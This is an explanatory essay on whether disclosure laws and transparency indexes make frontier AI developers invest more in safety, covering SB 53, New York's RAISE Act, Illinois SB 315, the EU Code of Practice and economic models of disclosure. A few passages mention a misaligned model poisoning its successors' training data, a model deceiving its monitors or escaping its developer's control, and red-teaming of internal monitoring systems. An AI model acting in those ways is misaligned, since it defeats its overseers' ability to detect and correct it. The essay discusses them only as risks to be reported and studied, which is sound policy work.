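# Public disclosure of AI developers' safety decisions: does it make them provide more safety?

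## What does it mean for an AI developer to provide safety, and why might public knowledge matter?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each company decides how hard to look for dangers in a new model and how much to spend on reducing them, beyond what is legally required. A bad decision could hurt people who never bought the product. One proposed remedy is disclosure, which means making information available outside the company. If outsiders knew what a developer had found and what it had done about it, the developer might take more care. Disclosure is public when anyone can read the information and confidential when only a regulator or an auditor can.

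Disclosure is supposed to increase the provision of safety, which is what a developer spends and gives up to lower the risk from its systems. The developer spends on testing, safeguards and security, and what it gives up is mostly revenue from models that it delays, restricts or never releases. A long safety document does not count as provision, and neither does a year without accidents, which may be luck.

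### What developers decide and what outsiders can see

A developer starts making safety decisions before it has a product. It can remove dangerous material, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, from the training data. It chooses which benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) to run and how much red-teaming (having people or automated systems attack the model to find weaknesses) to do. It can add filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it can monitor accounts for signs of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes such safeguards as useful but imperfect. Filters, for instance, are very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but they take extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

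A company can limit a model to its own staff, open it to selected users, release it with safeguards, hold it back for more tests, or stop developing it. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them and what they will do if they find them. Under the version of Meta's framework in that review, the company would not release a model that it rated "high" risk and would stop developing one that it rated "critical". The South Korean company Naver would limit a risky system to authorised users or withhold it until further safety measures were in place, depending on the use. These measures cost money, and a developer that waits for more test results may lose market share to one that does not.

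Outsiders can easily see some of these choices, such as when a model comes out, who may use it and, by trying it, roughly what it refuses to do. They can also read the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, test results and safeguards. They cannot see which tests the developer decided against, or the problems that came up in development but were left out of the card. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how open AI companies are, found that developers tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but reveal little about their methods. A reader may therefore learn that a model passed a test without learning whether the test was hard. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition added indicators and companies, so the drop does not measure how much any one company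 changed.

Internal deployment is even harder to observe. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) focus on models that write code, generate training data or help run evaluations inside the company. A misaligned or compromised model in such a role could poison the training data of its successors before they reach any customer. Public information about these uses is fragmentary. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff widely used a model called Mythos during the later stages of its development, and OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to debug Codex's own training. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how long their models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get a model to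 fool its monitors.

They cite one episode that suggests outside scrutiny can find problems a developer has missed. David Rein, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had given him access, so his findings are evidence for expert access, and they don't show whether publishing a description of the same systems would have uncovered any problems.

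### Who bears the harm

Suppose a travel agency's website chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay for an AI model that makes fewer such mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes cases like this mathematically. In its setup, one AI provider sells access to several competing firms. Accidents directly harm the firms but not the provider. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model is worth more to the firms and the provider bargains with them over the fee. But it keeps only part of the value it creates for them, so it may invest less than would be best for the market as a whole, even though every buyer in the analysis cares about safety and can pay for it.

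Tsoy also assumes that the firms bargain after the provider has chosen its level of safety, and that they know what that level is. If they didn't know, a careful provider would have trouble charging for its care. The results are theoretical and don't draw on data from real contracts. They cover everyday errors but not catastrophic risks.

The agreement between a developer and its customer also leaves out most of the other people the product affects. An externality is a cost that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. When somebody uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person without consent, the victim is harmed but the paying customer gets what he wanted, so paying closer attention to customers' wishes would not fix the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a typical market failure, because the cost of developing the product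 leaves out part of its cost to society. Courts could use liability to make the developer pay for the harm, but victims often cannot trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firms that build applications and the people who use them.

The same safeguard can reduce both kinds of harm. Better resistance to manipulation, for example, might protect a business customer's data and also stop a stranger from using the model to attack a hospital. The customer pays to protect its data, and the hospital benefits incidentally. A safeguard that protected only the hospital would not bring in that customer's money.

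### Clean air and safe models

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be stopped from using and that one person's use does not reduce. Clean air is the usual example. A resident who breathes it leaves no less for the neighbours, and nobody can reserve it for the households that paid for it, so every household would rather let the others pay.

In an industrial city, clean air is also a regulatory public good, one that exists because a government sets and enforces rules. A factory owner who fits a filter pays the whole cost but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so few would do it unprompted. Emission limits change that if they are enforced. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998), a survey of research on environmental enforcement, starts from the point that rules are useful only so far as firms comply with them.

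Lowering the risk of catastrophe is one part of AI safety that fits this description well. If a safeguard prevents an AI-assisted pandemic, it protects everyone, including the customers of companies that built no safeguard. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that markets may under-provide safety because a company pays the full cost, cannot capture the full benefit, and can hope to rely on others' efforts instead.

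Safety research is also a public good, with some qualifications. Every developer can use a discovery about how to make models harder to misuse, and one developer's use does not leave less for the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that such research has large upfront costs and benefits firms that did not pay for it, which is the standard argument for public grants. However, secrecy or intellectual property can keep others from using a discovery for a while, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety techniques also make models more capable, which gives companies and states a reason to keep them private. The researchers and computing power needed for the work are not public goods, because an engineer who works for one company is not working for another. A chatbot that gives its paying customers sound advice is not a public good either.

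AI safety is only partly regulated. Clean air depends on limits on what factories may emit, whereas early AI laws such as California's SB 53, passed in 2025, rely more on transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. This leaves much of the level of safety up to the developer.

### A safeguard that does not pay

In an invented example, a safeguard costs $30 million and reduces expected harm by $50 million. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Society would gain $20 million from the safeguard. But the developer bears only 10% of the harm, through lost customers or lawsuits, and third parties bear the rest. The safeguard would therefore cost the developer $30 million and save it only $5 million, so the developer does not build it.

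Now suppose that leaving the safeguard out becomes public knowledge and that this adds an amount *x* to the developer's expected loss. The developer builds if

0.10 × 50 + *x* > 30,

that is, if *x* is greater than 25. Only the difference between building and not building counts towards *x*. If newspapers would attack the company just as fiercely with the safeguard in place, publicity adds nothing to the incentive, however unpleasant it may be.

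The same arithmetic shows how publicity can fail to reduce harm. Suppose publicity adds 40, which is well over what is needed, but the developer has a third option. For 10, it can rewrite its documents and pick more flattering tests, which would end the criticism but leave the harm in place.

| The developer's choice | Its cost without publicity | Its cost when publicity adds 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 45 |
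| Build the safeguard | 30 | 30 |
| Improve the presentation only | 15 | 15 |

With publicity, the developer improves its presentation instead of doing nothing. If outsiders could tell that the new documents improved only the presentation, that option would cost 55, and the developer would choose the safeguard.

Too much public pressure can also lead a developer to build a safeguard that costs more than the harm it prevents. That would have happened here if the safeguard had cost 60 and publicity had been worth more than 55 to the developer.

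### From publication to a safer model

The value of *x* depends on other people's behaviour. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied eight American disclosure systems and described an "action cycle" that runs from new information, through the perceptions and actions of its users, to the response of the organisation that disclosed it. For an AI developer the cycle comes down to five links:

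1. The developer, or someone else, publishes the information.
2. Someone outside understands it.
3. That audience acts on it.
4. The developer expects the action.
5. The developer changes its safety rather than its presentation.

Each uncertain step between a poor test result and lost contracts reduces the developer's expected loss. Suppose the developer in the earlier example would lose 80 in contracts if customers understood a poor test result and left. It puts the chance that they understand the result at one half and, if they do, the chance that they leave at one half. Its expected loss is then 20, less than the 25 needed for it to add the safeguard, so it leaves the safeguard out.

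Few readers can judge a red-teaming result unaided, so the second link often depends on a third party. In *Targeting Transparency*, a short review of such policies, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) note that third parties can translate complex information for consumers or press the issue politically, though their aims may differ from those of the people they claim to represent. People also need alternatives to be able to act on what they learn. Fung and colleagues observe that labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact partly because workers had few other jobs to choose from and little power to change the ones they had.

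The fourth link is worded with "expects" because firms often act before the public reacts. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their releases were published. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, since a disclosure that provoked no public reaction may already have changed firms' behavior.

On the fifth link, Fung and colleagues say that a disclosure policy has effects when it changes behaviour, but is effective only when that change advances the policy's aim. Some of those same manufacturers reported lower pollution after changing only their estimating techniques or definitions. A developer that rewrites its system card after bad press has responded to disclosure, but it hasn't made anyone safer unless it also tests more, strengthens its safeguards or waits longer before release.

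### Who might act

Nine audiences could supply the third link. Users can switch to another product, and business customers can write safety into their contracts. Investors can demand a higher return for the risk, and insurers can charge higher premiums. Employees can object, leave or decline to join. Journalists can uncover what the documents omit and explain what they include, and voters can reward politicians who take up the issue. Regulators can investigate and penalise, and rival developers can copy good practice or advertise their own. How much pressure each audience applies is a separate question. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that wider scrutiny would push less cautious developers to invest more in safety, but they rely on analogies with industries such as health care and finance and do not measure the effect.

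Users and business customers have the most direct influence on a developer's revenue, but they have the least reason to punish harm to strangers. Limited evidence suggests that business customers do get information for themselves. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the website of the index described above, reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open in 2025 than the other nine. They earned around five times as many points, on average, for openness about how they build their models. With only four companies in the group, something other than customer demand could explain the gap, and openness is not the same as safety.

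Preventing harm to third parties depends more on people who act on others' behalf, especially regulators. The public can matter indirectly by telling an agency where to look. Goeschl and Jürgens (2012) note that citizens who report possible breaches of environmental rules have been credited with improving both the environment and the efficiency of regulation. They conclude more cautiously from their own game-theoretic analysis that efforts to improve citizens' reporting are likely to have subtle effects.

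Because developers compete, disclosure could either increase or reduce safety. Charnock and colleagues think a company might improve its internal practices to look "best in class" after a competitor reveals better ones. They also warn that if a developer revealed that it had shifted a lot of computing power to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research.

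## What must AI developers publish about safety, and what do they publish?

As of December 2026, three American states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety information. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 is phased in from the same day. Many of the same companies also fall under the European Union's AI Act. Congress has passed no comparable federal law.

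The state laws are similar. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments. It must also tell officials about serious incidents and the risks of using its own models internally, but most of that information is not made public.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
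| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | At least 10^25 |
| Revenue that triggers the main duties | Over $500 million | $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| What the public gets | Framework; report with each model | The same, plus a list of registered developers | The same, plus redacted audit summaries | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
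| What officials get | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The same | The same, plus full audit reports | Full frameworks and model reports; incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

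### What California makes public

California's SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it counts as a "large frontier developer" and must disclose much more.

For each new model, all frontier developers must publish the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a few other basic facts. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, while smaller ones don't have to publish any risk assessment. A large developer can put all this in a system card, so a company that already published thorough system cards may have had little to change.

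SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes harms such as a chatbot's bad legal advice or an image generator's sexual pictures of a real person, so a developer can leave them out of its reports without breaking the law.

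A large developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it responds to dangerous capabilities, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the law requires it to comply with whatever it has written, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The duty to comply could encourage vague drafting, because a company that promises very little has very little to breach.

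Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January, uses it only internally until May, and then releases it. In February, its tests suggest that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The company's published framework describes in general terms how it handles such a finding, but SB 53 doesn't require a public report on this model until May. That duty begins at deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to others, so the company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it never releases. While it uses the model only internally, it must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.

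If a thief copies a model's weights, SB 53 requires the company to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. But the company must report a model that deceives its monitors, even if nobody is injured, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

California's public-records law does not apply to incident reports or to the summaries about internal use because, according to the legislature, publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. That may show lawmakers which problems are common, but it won't help a customer avoid a careless company. Developers may also redact the documents they publish for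 reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security. They must explain what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the penalty clause applies only to large developers. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. One such fine would not persuade a developer to build a $30 million safeguard, but it could more easily persuade one to publish an accurate document, which costs much less. No penalty under the law appears to have been reported by December 2026.

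Someone also has to discover a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority, if those staff have reasonable cause. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports, not theirs.

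### Faster reports in New York, audits in Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Another law firm's comparison, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

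New York's act differs from California's mainly in how developers deal with officials. A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department may write whatever rules it needs to implement the act, whereas California's agency lacks such broad power. New York could therefore ask for more detail later without a new law. Large developers will also pay for the office and register with it, and the office will publish a list of those that have done so.

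Summaries of the New York penalties differ. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as starting at $1 million. BillTrack50's figures match the scale Illinois adopted.

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028 to examine whether they followed their safety frameworks. No other state requires such audits. According to National Law Review, the public will get a redacted summary of each audit, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General will get the full report. The audits address the complaint that nobody systematically checks compliance with SB 53, but they check a developer against its own framework, so a company could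 pass by carefully following a weak one.

Most of the Illinois duties, including publishing the framework and reports on new models, also begin in 2028. A ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk starts a year earlier. Sources differ on when developers must begin reporting incidents. National Law Review gives January 2028, but a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, gives January 2027.

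### Europe's better-informed regulator

According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for company staff, the EU AI Act covers companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office exempts them. This is a tenth of the American computing threshold. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it meets the act's requirements.

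The Code covers much more than disclosure. At a minimum, signatories must protect their models against insiders and non-state outside attackers. They should normally bring in independent evaluators for a new frontier model, and the Code recommends at least twenty business days of access for evaluation before release. Signatories must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which the state laws do not include among catastrophic risks.

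Much of this information goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Signatories give it their full frameworks and a report on each model. Measure 10.2 of the Code requires them to publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. European officials may therefore know much more than American officials, while the European public knows no more than the American public.

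Incident deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Kodama and Chen note that cybersecurity breaches include the theft of model weights. A signatory would thus have to report such a theft to the EU even if nobody had been hurt, whereas SB 53 lets a company not disclose it.

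The possible fines are also larger. Under Article 101 of the act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use this power.

### "Trust but verify"

Legislators asked developers for information instead of ordering them to build particular safeguards, partly because they did not know which safeguards to order. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, recommended an approach based on the maxim "trust but verify". A month later Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

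The fullest defence of the idea is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. It argues that policymakers face an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, but serious harm may come while policymakers wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing that evidence while leaving the choice of safeguards to the companies, which have most of the technical expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

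Disclosure can inform legislation even if it puts no pressure on the company that discloses. If eight incident reports from four developers all involved the same flaw in the monitoring of AI agents, the legislature would have grounds to require every developer to fix it, even if no customer had read the reports and no newspaper had complained. Confidential reports would serve this purpose as well as public ones. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe the law's provisions as "evidence-generating transparency measures", and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly presents disclosure as the source of the information that future AI policy will need.

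Lawmakers need evidence they can compare across developers, but SB 53 does little to provide it. In the law's opening findings, the legislature says that voluntary reporting has been inconsistent and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law then lets each developer define its own thresholds and choose its own assessments, which helps the law keep up with the technology but makes the evidence harder to use. If one company reports that its model stayed below its threshold for biological risk and another reports that its model crossed its own threshold, an official cannot tell from this which model is more dangerous.

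SB 53 also provides little verification. It lets officials review incident reports and lets the Attorney General sue, but it doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect a developer or order an audit. The Carnegie report supports SB 53 but says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, all of which have a direct interest in the law. The report's case for SB 53 is mostly about what disclosure could achieve, since the law had been in force for less than a year when the report came out.

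These laws may also have changed little at the largest companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed and that those that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. SB 53's findings state that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the law mainly adds legal consequences for breaking or misdescribing a promise, along with the reports to officials. It may have changed more at companies that published less. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), sees the laws' modesty as an advantage because he considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

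### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump's administration has tried for a year to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws with federal law. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quoted the White House's position that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". A federal law to that effect would cover SB 53 and its counterparts fairly directly.

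Congress has discussed replacing the state laws with a similar federal law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would also have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. These terms were stricter than those in California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, observed in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the draft's provisions on frontier models closely matched the three state laws.

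Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

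By early December none of this had become law. Industry and state representatives were still arguing over how far a national standard should displace state rules, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). But a state may weaken its own rules without a federal statute. Colorado had passed a different kind of AI law, on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a lighter one based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

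### How much do companies tell?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows what companies published before most of these duties applied. Its researchers, at Stanford and elsewhere, break transparency into 100 yes-or-no questions. Some are about how a model is made, such as where the data came from and how much computing power the training used. Others are about the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, or what happens after release, including who uses it and for what. A company earns one point for each item it discloses adequately, whether the result it publishes is good or bad.

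The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. In 2023 the researchers looked for the information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to report it. Participating companies each disclosed an average of about 17 items that had not been public before, which accounted for much of the increase. So companies did say more when a respected outsider asked them to and published their scores. However, companies could decline to take part, and those that agreed were probably more willing than most. The exercise tested only whether companies would release information, which asks less of them than adding a new safeguard.

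The 2025 average of about 40 is not directly comparable with earlier averages because the index changed that year. Comparing companies within the 2025 edition is more reliable because they all faced the same questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle.

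The researchers suggest that these large developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little to gain from a very high one. If that is right, an index mostly pressures the lowest-scoring companies. A developer with 15 points would have a reason to reach 40, but one with 40 would get no better publicity for reaching 60 and might reveal commercially useful information in the process.

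The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Large developers may also be reluctant to describe their training data because copyright owners could use the description in court, which would lower their scores regardless of any concern for reputation. Looking at questions that carry no legal or commercial risk could help distinguish the two explanations. If reputation explains the scores, large developers should score below full marks on those questions too.

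### Grading safety from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* that tries to judge companies' safety practices as well as their openness. For the Summer 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on seven companies from published documents, outside research and a questionnaire sent to the companies. They sorted this evidence into 33 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. A panel of independent experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area.

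Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. xAI and Meta each received a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D on existential safety. The next edition, in December 2025, covered eight companies, and again none scored above a C+ overall.

Expert graders can notice things that a count of disclosures would miss. A company may get credit on a yes-or-no question just for having a framework, while a panel can object that the framework sets no clear threshold or lets the chief executive waive any requirement. But the grades depend on the panel's standards. A low mark for existential safety partly reflects a belief that companies should already have credible plans for controlling AI more capable than people, and a grader who considers such systems remote would be more lenient. The ranking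 of companies may be more reliable than the absolute grades, because the same reviewers applied the same standards to every company.

Neither index measures safety directly. If two developers had identical safeguards, but one described them in a 200-page system card and the other in three pages, the first would get better marks from both indexes, although its model would be no safer. A developer that spent heavily on security but kept the details secret, possibly for good reason, would also look worse than it was. If average grades rose after SB 53 came into force, developers could be testing more, or only writing more about the tests they already ran.

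The part of the *AI Safety Index* on current harms is less exposed to this problem because it uses results from outside benchmarks, which researchers can run on a released model without relying on the developer's account. These benchmarks mostly measure everyday failures, such as complying with harmful requests. They reveal little about how well a company protects its model weights or supervises the models it uses internally. Outsiders still depend largely on what the company chooses or is required to report about those practices.

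## When do informed users make safety pay?

If customers will pay for safety, a developer with an unusually safe model has a commercial reason to prove that it is safe. Customers then start to read other developers' silence as bad news, so all but the worst disclose voluntarily, which economists call unravelling. If AI markets worked this way, laws such as SB 53 would add little, at least for the risks that customers care about.

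Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed the argument independently. It explains why information might be disclosed and what must be true of buyers and sellers for that to happen.

### How silence becomes bad news

In a hypothetical market, three developers sell AI models that differ only in safety. A buyer who knew how safe each model was would pay $90 for the safest, $60 for the middle one and $30 for the least safe. Each developer knows how safe its own model is and can prove it for free. Buyers know the three values but can't tell the models apart unless a developer discloses how safe its model is.

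1. If nobody discloses, buyers pay the average value, $60, for any of the models.
2. The safest developer can get $90 by proving how safe its model is, so it does.
3. Buyers now know that a silent developer has one of the other two models, and they pay $45, the average of those.
4. The middle developer can get $60 by disclosing, so it does too.
5. Only the least safe developer is left, and buyers pay it $30 whether it discloses or not.

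Milgrom's seller has more choices. He has several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that grows with the amount he sells. He can conceal any of the data or be as vague as he likes, but he can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes that it is very unfavourable, so the seller does best by revealing everything. Vagueness doesn't help him either. If a developer said only that its model had scored below the company's danger threshold, a sceptical buyer would assume that it had scored just below.

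Once buyers can see how safe each model is, developers also have a reason to make their models safer. Suppose the least safe developer could raise its model to the middle level of safety for $20 per sale. The improvement would bring in another $30 per sale if buyers could see it, and nothing if they couldn't.

Unravelling is clearly incomplete in AI. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that developers reveal little about how they test for risks, which a customer worried about safety would want to know.

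### Why unravelling stalls in AI

The argument holds only if buyers notice when a developer discloses nothing. Someone who has never heard of a system card won't wonder why a model lacks one, and will go on paying $60 for the model. The least safe developer then earns twice what it would earn from a sceptical buyer. Even an expert may not notice that a developer left out a red-teaming result, because they would have to know that the developer ran the test.

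Buyers must also be able to believe what they read. If the least safe developer can claim to have the safest model and nobody can check, every developer will make the same claim and buyers will go back to paying $60. A safe model that costs $70 to supply would then disappear from the market. Penalties for false statements help, but they don't stop a developer from truthfully reporting that its model passed an easy test.

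Sellers may not know how safe their own products are. Suppose three of six developers have untested models, worth $60 each on average, while the other three have tested theirs and found them to be worth $90, $60 and $30. The developers with the $90 and $60 models disclose their results. The one with the $30 model stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from the three that never tested. They pay the average value of the four silent developers' models, $52.50, so the developer gains $22.50 by hiding its result. Ignorance is a plausible excuse in AI, since even careful developers can't be sure that their tests have found every dangerous capability, and some developers may be tempted not to test because they can use that excuse.

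Disclosure can also harm a developer, for example by giving away trade secrets or providing evidence for a copyright lawsuit. If proving quality cost $20 per sale, the safest of the original three developers would still do it to raise its price from $60 to $90. But the middle developer would then have to spend $20 to raise its price by only $15, from $45 to $60, so it would stay silent and the unravelling would stop there.

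Sometimes a seller has a reason to hide good news. Harbaugh and To (2005) studied cases in which the audience already knows something about the seller's quality. Among sellers with the same good news, the worst gain the most from announcing it, so an announcement can make a seller look mediocre. A respected developer might therefore not advertise that its model passed a basic safety test. Harbaugh and To conclude that such a seller can benefit when a rule requires disclosure or a third party reports the news, because the seller no longer looks too eager.

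### How many users have to check?

Most people will never read a system card, but they might follow a journalist or reviewer who does. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask whether following such commentators could be enough to make developers choose safety without government regulation. One of their examples is the Google search feature that suggested putting glue on pizza in 2024. Google adjusted the feature after the suggestion spread on social media and then in the press.

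In the game-theoretic model, a developer makes either a safe or an unsafe product. Safety costs the developer *c*, and each adoption gives the developer a benefit *b*, whether or not the product is safe. A user gains from adopting a safe product, loses from adopting an unsafe one, and gets nothing by refusing. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others follow a free source that recommends products at random, or pay for a source that investigates developers and judges them correctly with probability *q*.

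The developer's average benefit from each kind of user, before the cost of safety, is as follows.

| Kind of user | Benefit if the product is safe | Benefit if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | *b* | *b* |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the free source | 0.5*b* | 0.5*b* |
| Follows the paid source | *qb* | (1 − *q*)*b* |

Only users who follow the paid source treat safe and unsafe products differently. If they make up a share *g* of all users, safety brings in an extra *g* × (2*q* − 1) × *b*. Safe development therefore pays when

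*g* × (2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*.

In one of the paper's main examples, the source is right 90% of the time, adoption is worth 0.4 to the developer and safety costs 0.2. The left side is then 0.32 × *g*, so safety is worth its cost to the developer only if more than 62.5% of users follow the paid source. If the source were right only 70% of the time, safety wouldn't be worth its cost even if every user followed the source.

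The required share is high in that example because safety uses up half of what the developer earns from an adoption. The share falls in proportion to the cost of safety.

| Cost of safety as a share of the benefit from adoption | Source right 70% of the time | Source right 80% | Source right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 33.3% | 25% |
| 50% | Impossible | 83.3% | 62.5% |

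A small group of attentive users could thus bring in enough revenue to cover the cost of a cheap safeguard, but hardly enough to cover a long delay in releasing a profitable model. Their share of revenue matters more than their number, so one bank that tests models before buying them may influence a developer more than thousands of people with free accounts.

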